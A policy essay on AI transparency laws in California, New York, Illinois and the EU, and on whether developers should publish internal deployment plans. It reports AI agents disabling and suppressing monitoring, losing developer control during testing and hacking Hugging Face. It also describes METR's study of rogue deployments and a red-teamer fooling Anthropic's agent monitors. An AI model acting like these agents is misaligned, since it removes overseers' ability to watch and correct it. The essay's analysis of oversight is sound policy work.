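The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The table compares the main duties, using the revised New York law in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Operations" are the calculations a developer performs to train a model.

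| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
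| What goes only to an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Notice of models above the threshold; incident reports; under the Code, the full framework and model report |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
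| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for the first nine months of 2026. In Europe, a developer with annual revenue of $44 billion could face a fine of about $1.3 billion. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revision cut both by 90 percent. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a hospital that suffered because a developer hid a danger couldn't sue under these laws.

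### Policies and test results, but few plans

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks it finds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds and could comply without promising to pause anything.

A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to stop training under certain conditions has some legal force while it stays in the document. This gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. The developer can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to wait is the sort of change this rule allows.

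The report that accompanies each new model mostly covers work the developer has already done. It summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. It also gives the model's intended uses and release date, but the developer can publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a hospital might not learn the date until that day. A system card published on release day, like Astra's, would meet the deadline.

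New York and Illinois also require a "disclosure statement" before a large developer can operate a frontier model there. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about what the company intends to build.

European law includes a few duties that cover future models. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. It can learn this before training ends because companies allocate computing power in advance. Under the Code, signatories also estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. This is close to the "expected capabilities, with rough dates" that a deployment plan would contain. But the full estimate goes to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories publish only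 a summary of their framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

New York may eventually require more. S. 8828 lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider extra publication requirements, and its examples include "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase could mean sharing companies' plans, or writing plans for sharing information after an incident. The surrounding text fits the second reading better. Either way, the office could propose a rule on deployment plans without waiting for the legislature, though a developer would probably challenge it in court.

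### What happens inside the company

The American laws cover internal deployment. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews a model's risks before using it "extensively internally", and how the developer manages the risk that the model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

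These summaries would leave out much of what a deployment plan should reveal. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to cause the harm in particular ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computers without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

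A company that let its communications team use an unreleased model to discredit critics would have nothing to report unless it thought this could lead to a disaster of that kind. The same goes for a company that keeps its best model in-house to gain an unbeatable commercial lead. Kokotajlo's worry about a small group gaining unchecked power mostly falls outside the definition, and SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

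How much a summary of "any assessment" discloses also depends on how much the company assesses. If the company examines a model thoroughly in January and gives it new powers in February without a fresh assessment, the next summary may not mention them. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for these summaries and tell the state, whereas New York and Illinois require their agencies to agree to it.

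The public won't see the summaries either. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and restrict which officials can read them. From January 2027, California's office must publish a yearly report, but only on safety incidents and with the companies' names removed, so a Californian could read everything the state publishes without learning what a developer was using its unreleased models for.

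In Europe, Measure 7.1 of the Code of Practice is better suited to the problem because it covers use as well as risk. A signatory's model report has to describe how the model has been used and how the company expects it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A developer that had spent a year using a model to write code for its successor would have to report that.

A signatory normally doesn't have to give the AI Office a model report until it puts the model on the European market, which may be after months of internal use. If the company never releases the model, it may not have to submit one at all. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. Lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion covers a model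 that only generates training data for a product, because the data is plainly important to the product but customers never use the model that made it.

### What a company may black out

A developer publishing a document under SB 53 may remove whatever is necessary to protect any of the following:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States.

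A developer may also remove anything that another law bars it from publishing. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. New York and Illinois copied the clause almost word for word. Signatories to the European code can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

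No official approves these redactions beforehand, so the strict requirement that they be "necessary" depends on someone enforcing it. A developer might replace a page with a note reading "removed to protect trade secrets", and a reader couldn't tell whether the page described a valuable training method or an embarrassing disagreement about safety.

If a state required a deployment plan and used the same clause, a company could reasonably argue for removing entries that would help rivals or attackers, such as its research priorities and security arrangements. It would struggle to justify removing the name of the committee that approves internal deployments or the conditions for suspending a model. Companies could therefore use the exceptions to withhold much of a plan, particularly if courts accepted their own view of what counts as a trade secret, but they would still have to publish most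 of the details about governance.

Omission is a bigger problem today than redaction. In the required framework, a company can describe in general terms how it "approaches" internal risk. It can leave out a list of forbidden uses without redacting anything, so readers see no sign that the list is missing.

### Who checks

California relies on public disclosure partly because of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have imposed testing and safety obligations on developers. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the work.

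The report argued that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and that policymakers need some of that knowledge to make good decisions. It cited the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had evidence of harm from their own researchers but encouraged the public to doubt it. If AI companies publish how they test and protect their models, outside researchers can compare their practices, and a company that does less than its rivals has to explain why.

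Li, Cuéllar and Chayes didn't think publication was enough. A company can publish a misleading account, and openness about security can help attackers. Their principle was "trust but verify", so they also recommended third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents to the government.

An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill kept its incident reports and whistleblower protections but lost much of its verification. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of developers, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties.

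Illinois has gone further and become the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, a large developer has to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the full versions of everything the company has published with redactions, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

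The audit should help with bad redactions. The redaction rule is in the part of the Illinois act that the auditor has to check, so an auditor who found that a company had blacked out something embarrassing but harmless could report a violation. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. A compliance audit also can't fix a weak framework. If the framework permits a dangerous internal use, the auditor may correctly find that the company followed it.

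Elsewhere in the United States, the main checks are employees and subpoenas. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues about a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. An engineer could report under this provision that a redaction was hiding a broken promise, but it doesn't protect her if she sends the unredacted page to a newspaper. The provision is still a big improvement on the exit agreements that Saunders described.

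### Can a state force a company to explain itself?

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, the government generally can't force people or companies to say things. Courts make an exception for commercial disclosures. Since *Zauderer* (1985), states have usually been able to make businesses include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services in their advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't too burdensome. Courts review other compelled speech much more strictly.

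California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publicly disclose information about their training data, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Developers have to post a summary that covers matters such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in a December 2025 lawsuit, arguing that it compelled the company to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation.

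In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it went on. He thought xAI had relied too much on abstract claims about valuable datasets and hadn't shown which of its own secrets the law would expose. The ruling left the law in force but did not make a final decision on whether it is constitutional.

Even if California wins, AB 2013 would be a limited precedent for deployment plans, because it covers facts about what a company has already done. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California suggest what legal problems a law about plans might face. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that made online businesses write reports on how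 their services might harm children. Businesses had to give those reports to the state on request, so having companies send their opinions to an official in confidence doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

Under these cases, some entries in a plan are much safer for a government to demand than others. Asking which committee approves internal deployment has a factual answer, but a state that ordered a company to explain why building superintelligence is morally justified would be demanding an opinion on one of the most disputed questions in politics. This is a problem for the moral case, because some of the things developers may owe the public most, such as their reasons for building dangerous systems at all, are also the hardest for an American government to compel.

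California could answer that catastrophic risk from a company's own product is closer to drug safety than to hate speech, and governments have long required drug companies to report dangers. That is a good argument, and the mostly procedural disclosures SB 53 requires were probably easier to defend than a requirement that companies explain their motives would be. If a company volunteers its reasons, California can punish some lies, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

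### The first tests

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune. OpenAI had treated the model as High-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could check the release against OpenAI's commitments only because the law had made the framework public, but the dispute also showed that a developer can benefit when its framework is unclear.

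The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the incident rules. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage from the attack, which began during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI may therefore have been able to argue that it didn't have to report the attack, even though it was one of the most serious known AI incidents.

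In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are general laws that long predate SB 53, and he can seek more than a $1 million fine under them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly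 risky ones.

The case is also a dispute about disclosure. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of what his office called a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office now says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

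OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major laboratory faces. No court has tested the allegations. If they are accurate, even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get a full account from a developer, so a redacted framework on a website probably doesn't give the public one.

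The Associated Press also reports an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

### Will Washington replace the state laws?

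Attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI have so far failed. The Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in July 2025. That November, supporters tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). The bill passed without the provision.

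In December 2025, President Trump then issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the states' rules stay in force unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority displaces them.

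Illinois passed its law after the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. All three states' laws provide for a federal standard. California and New York would let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also required outside audits.

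California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbids a developer to discuss a particular internal use, the developer may not have to tell California about the risks of that use, even in confidence.

Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, but it adds very little public disclosure. It deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could set up strong controls, hire an excellent auditor and give the findings to its board without publishing any of them.

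## Could partial disclosure satisfy the moral case?

People who want AI companies to publish their deployment plans usually want someone competent to check the plan and the people it affects to know about it in time to object. Partial disclosure can achieve one without the other. For example, an auditor who reports only to a company's board can check a plan that the public doesn't see. A company could also share the plan confidentially with a regulator, let outside evaluators publish their conclusions, publish the plan late, or publish it with the sensitive parts removed.

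### Telling only a regulator

If a company gives its full plan to a regulator in confidence, its rivals don't see it and foreign spies have to work harder to get it. The company also avoids bad publicity, which may make it more honest. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer under pressure to publish may avoid examining its own practices closely, because it would have to disclose anything embarrassing it found. A company that had never tested whether its staff could misuse an unreleased model might admit this to an official, who could then press it to run the test.

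California's confidential summaries already work this way for catastrophic risks from internal use. A fuller version would cover the whole plan.

If only a regulator saw the plans, the public couldn't judge how the regulator handled them. Suppose an official reads that a company will let a model approve changes to its successor's training code, and she takes no action. The public couldn't tell whether she found the safeguards convincing or had too many other reports to examine this one closely.

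### What METR learned and could publish

Independent evaluators can tell the public more, because they can see confidential material and publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, made the most ambitious attempt at this so far in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models.

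METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and studied incidents that the companies had reported privately. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

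A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents. Playing a misbehaving model, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had also been monitoring his notes and brainstorming. The most capable models had to do long reasoning in writing, where a monitor could read it, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to use the same tricks.

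The public got these conclusions, much of the reasoning behind them and the questions METR had asked. It didn't get everything the companies had told METR, because the companies could redact any of it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project for METR, describes the negotiations. METR first had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions that were obviously relevant to misalignment. It could ask whether models were built to think in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs weren't. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

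Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR got them. Then, for months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to other researchers, many new considerations came up. Confidentiality therefore made the check itself worse, in addition to keeping information from the public.

### Why a private verdict may not be enough

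An accountant can audit a company's books in private because accountants broadly agree on what correct books look like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI safety has no comparable agreement. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and she thinks most companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove.

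She therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view on the hard scientific questions. They could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is difficult when both publish only a verdict.

Companies would benefit too. Cotra reports that they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from speed than company employees do, could also join the discussion.

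Her argument is about evidence that people might lose control of AI, so it gives little reason to publish a launch date. She also accepts some redaction. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explained that the company couldn't publish all its safety information, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The company said it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

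Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions, not just request them. METR can tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

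Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. An evaluator that could lose a larger contract with a laboratory has a reason to assess it leniently. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

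OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations:

- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.
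- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. She objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI hadn't met Altman's pledge.

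The terms also limit what the public will learn. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish its results on that model. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Outsiders will therefore learn the least about internal models, which are already the ones they know least about. Transluce can still report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

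Apollo has a different problem, because it can't always publish what it is told. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

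By late November, METR's team had access at Anthropic, Transluce was due to start at OpenAI in early December, and Apollo had not announced a start date. The OpenAI assessments cover models and safeguards but not the rest of a deployment plan, such as who will get access to a new model or what the company would do with a large lead.

### Publishing later

Some information is sensitive only for a while. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, then publish this after a short delay. A company could do the same with the exact dates of a training run, since nobody can sabotage a run that has finished.

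Delaying disclosure works when the secret loses its value before the decision becomes hard to reverse. A company might decide in January to release a model's weights in June, keep the plan private until March while it negotiates with partners, and still leave three months for objections. Internal deployment rarely allows so much time. If a model starts writing its successor's training code on 1 March and the company publishes the plan on 1 June, people hear about it after the model has done three months of work.

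Late publication still lets readers check whether the company followed its plan, as long as the company hasn't rewritten the plan in the meantime. The company could prove it hadn't by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan on the day it adopts it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file gives a different string. When the company published the plan, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the text was the original. Until then, people would know that a document existed but not what it said.

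### A public plan with parts removed

A company could also publish most of its plan straight away and leave out only what would help a rival or an attacker. Charnock and colleagues propose a detailed version of this for internal deployment, with questions in four categories. The table gives some of their questions, the risks they see in answering them and their remedies.

| Category | Some of the questions | Risks of answering | Remedies |
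| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? What share of internal computing do they use? | Rivals learn the company's research strategy, or speed up | Publish summaries; give sensitive figures to regulators, or to third parties under confidentiality agreements |
| Usage | What work do the models do? How long do they run without a person steering them? | Rivals learn how the company works; weak oversight attracts criticism | Describe the uses broadly in public; give details to trusted third parties |
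| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply, and how has the company tried to break them? | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish a general or redacted account; send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? How does it review its rules? | Poor practices become public; companies point to rivals with weaker rules | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the details in confidence |

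They want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a system card might leave out internal work that didn't contribute to the model on sale.

For a company unwilling to answer everything, they suggest four priorities: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how the capabilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards apply, and how many changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. The list is sensible for preventing accidents, but it leaves out prohibited uses and who has access, which matter most to someone worried about a small group gaining power.

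The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown how well it works. Charnock and colleagues based their questions on earlier research and existing disclosures, but they didn't test whether the answers would help a regulator or harm a company. For now, they leave developers to decide which details to publish.

They also acknowledge that a report is hard to verify without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic, because a company could avoid months of awkward questions by understating how long its agents run unsupervised, and SB 53's fines for false statements are small for a large developer.

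An evaluator who has seen the missing parts can make a redacted document more trustworthy. METR did this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. The public still couldn't read the five passages, but it now had METR's judgment, as well as Anthropic's, of what the full report supported.

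### Sorting an invented plan

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Kestrel and written a plan that includes the eight lines below. "Regulator-only" here includes evaluators who have agreed to keep the material confidential.

| Line in the plan | Who sees it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We expect Kestrel's successor to complete a week of research unaided by the third quarter of 2027, on a named test. | Public | Governments and employers need time to prepare, and the forecast reveals no method. |
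| From 1 March, about 300 staff will use Kestrel to write its successor's training code. | Public | Outsiders have no other way to learn about this before it starts. |
| Nobody may use Kestrel to investigate critics, find leakers or plan lobbying. | Public | The people this rule protects need to know that it exists. |
| We will suspend Kestrel if it disables a monitor, and only the board can restart it. | Public | Rivals gain almost nothing, and outsiders can hold the board to it. |
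| Our monitors miss these six kinds of action. | Regulator-only | An intruder, or Kestrel itself, could use the list, but someone outside should check that the company fixes the gaps. |
| We will use this new method to give the successor long-term memory. | Regulator-only | Rivals could copy it, but evaluators may need it to judge whether people can still monitor the model. |
| Kestrel goes on sale on 14 May at this price. | Secret until launch | A rival could launch first or undercut it. Publishing "the second quarter" gives most customers enough notice. |
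| These four engineers can copy the weights. | Secret | The names would help a thief, and an evaluator can test the access controls without them. |

Some of these choices are debatable. Rivals that read about the 300 staff might automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues raise the same risk about disclosing how much computing a company devotes to internal work. Leaving out the amount of computing could reduce the risk but not remove it. The launch date shouldn't always be secret either, because hospitals would need to know it if Kestrel could break into their systems.

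The company would also decide which lines of its own plan to publish, and it might withhold the rule about critics by calling it a confidential staff policy. An evaluator who saw all eight lines could object. The company could also publish a heading for every line it withheld, such as "gaps in monitoring", so that readers would notice if the plan had no heading for prohibited uses.

### From public safety cases to open research

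Kokotajlo's proposals for the AI Futures Project would disclose more than a redacted plan does. They include public capability scores, monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers, and a public safety case that staff could criticise freely.

These measures would complement embedded evaluators. METR's six researchers at Anthropic can use internal tools and question staff, which people querying a model from outside can't do. But ten thousand of those people could try far more ways to make it misbehave, and a company would struggle to fill so large a group with its friends. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a much wider range of critics.

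Letting staff comment freely would be a big change. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever access the contracts allow.

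Kokotajlo's measures would let a company keep its training methods secret, but AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which he later wrote with five others, would not. It recommends an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China reach such a deal in 2029, and all AI research becomes public. Outsiders can run the same experiments as researchers, while the weights stay protected even from the researchers.

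Cotra likes this idea partly because evaluators would no longer have to guess in advance which information they needed. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, she adds that researchers at competing companies could spot a dangerous practice and object in real time. A company would also find it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty, which would be especially dangerous in a system that a government or army relied on.

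She acknowledges that companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Open research would still face those obstacles. Under the deal, all companies would bear the commercial loss together, so no developer could adopt it alone on the same terms. Published methods might also help people improve models whose weights are already public, including for dangerous purposes.

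Even then, the public could see every experiment without learning what a chief executive meant to do with the results. A company would still need to publish a statement of its intentions, which would be much shorter than its code.

### Who can check, and who can object

The table applies both demands to the line in the Kestrel plan about using the model to write its successor's training code.

| Arrangement | Can someone competent check it? | Can affected people know and contest it before 1 March? |
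| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator only | Yes, if the regulator has enough expert staff | No |
| Evaluators under confidentiality | Yes, within the access the company allows | Only if the evaluators may publish it in time |
| Delayed publication | Yes, though outsiders can check only afterwards | No, if the delay runs past 1 March |
| Public plan with parts removed | Partly, unless an evaluator also sees the missing parts | Yes |
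| Nearly all research public | Yes, and anyone with the expertise can join in | Yes, if the company also publishes what it intends to do |

Even an excellent confidential audit can leave affected people with no chance to object to things the auditor wasn't examining. Suppose an auditor correctly concludes that Kestrel's coding work has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. A programmers' union might still object to how fast the company plans to automate its members' work. Someone in another country might think no private company should impose even that much risk on her.

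A private review could confirm that a deployment plan is safe, but people whose interests the plan would harm in other ways still need to see it before deployment. In the same way, neighbours who would lose their daylight to a planned tower need to see the drawings before construction starts, even if a building inspector has privately confirmed that the tower won't fall down.

Publishing the auditor's conclusions helps because people can at least argue about the risk. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report learned that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and could ask a legislator to act on that. But they couldn't object to a particular company's next internal deployment unless they knew about it.

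A company could largely meet both demands by publishing a redacted plan and letting an independent evaluator read the full version. It would also have to give people time to object before work began. If it published the Kestrel plan on a Friday evening and started work on Monday, people would know about the plan but have no real chance to contest it. Kokotajlo's public comments on safety cases could be a model, if the company answered the serious objections before it started.
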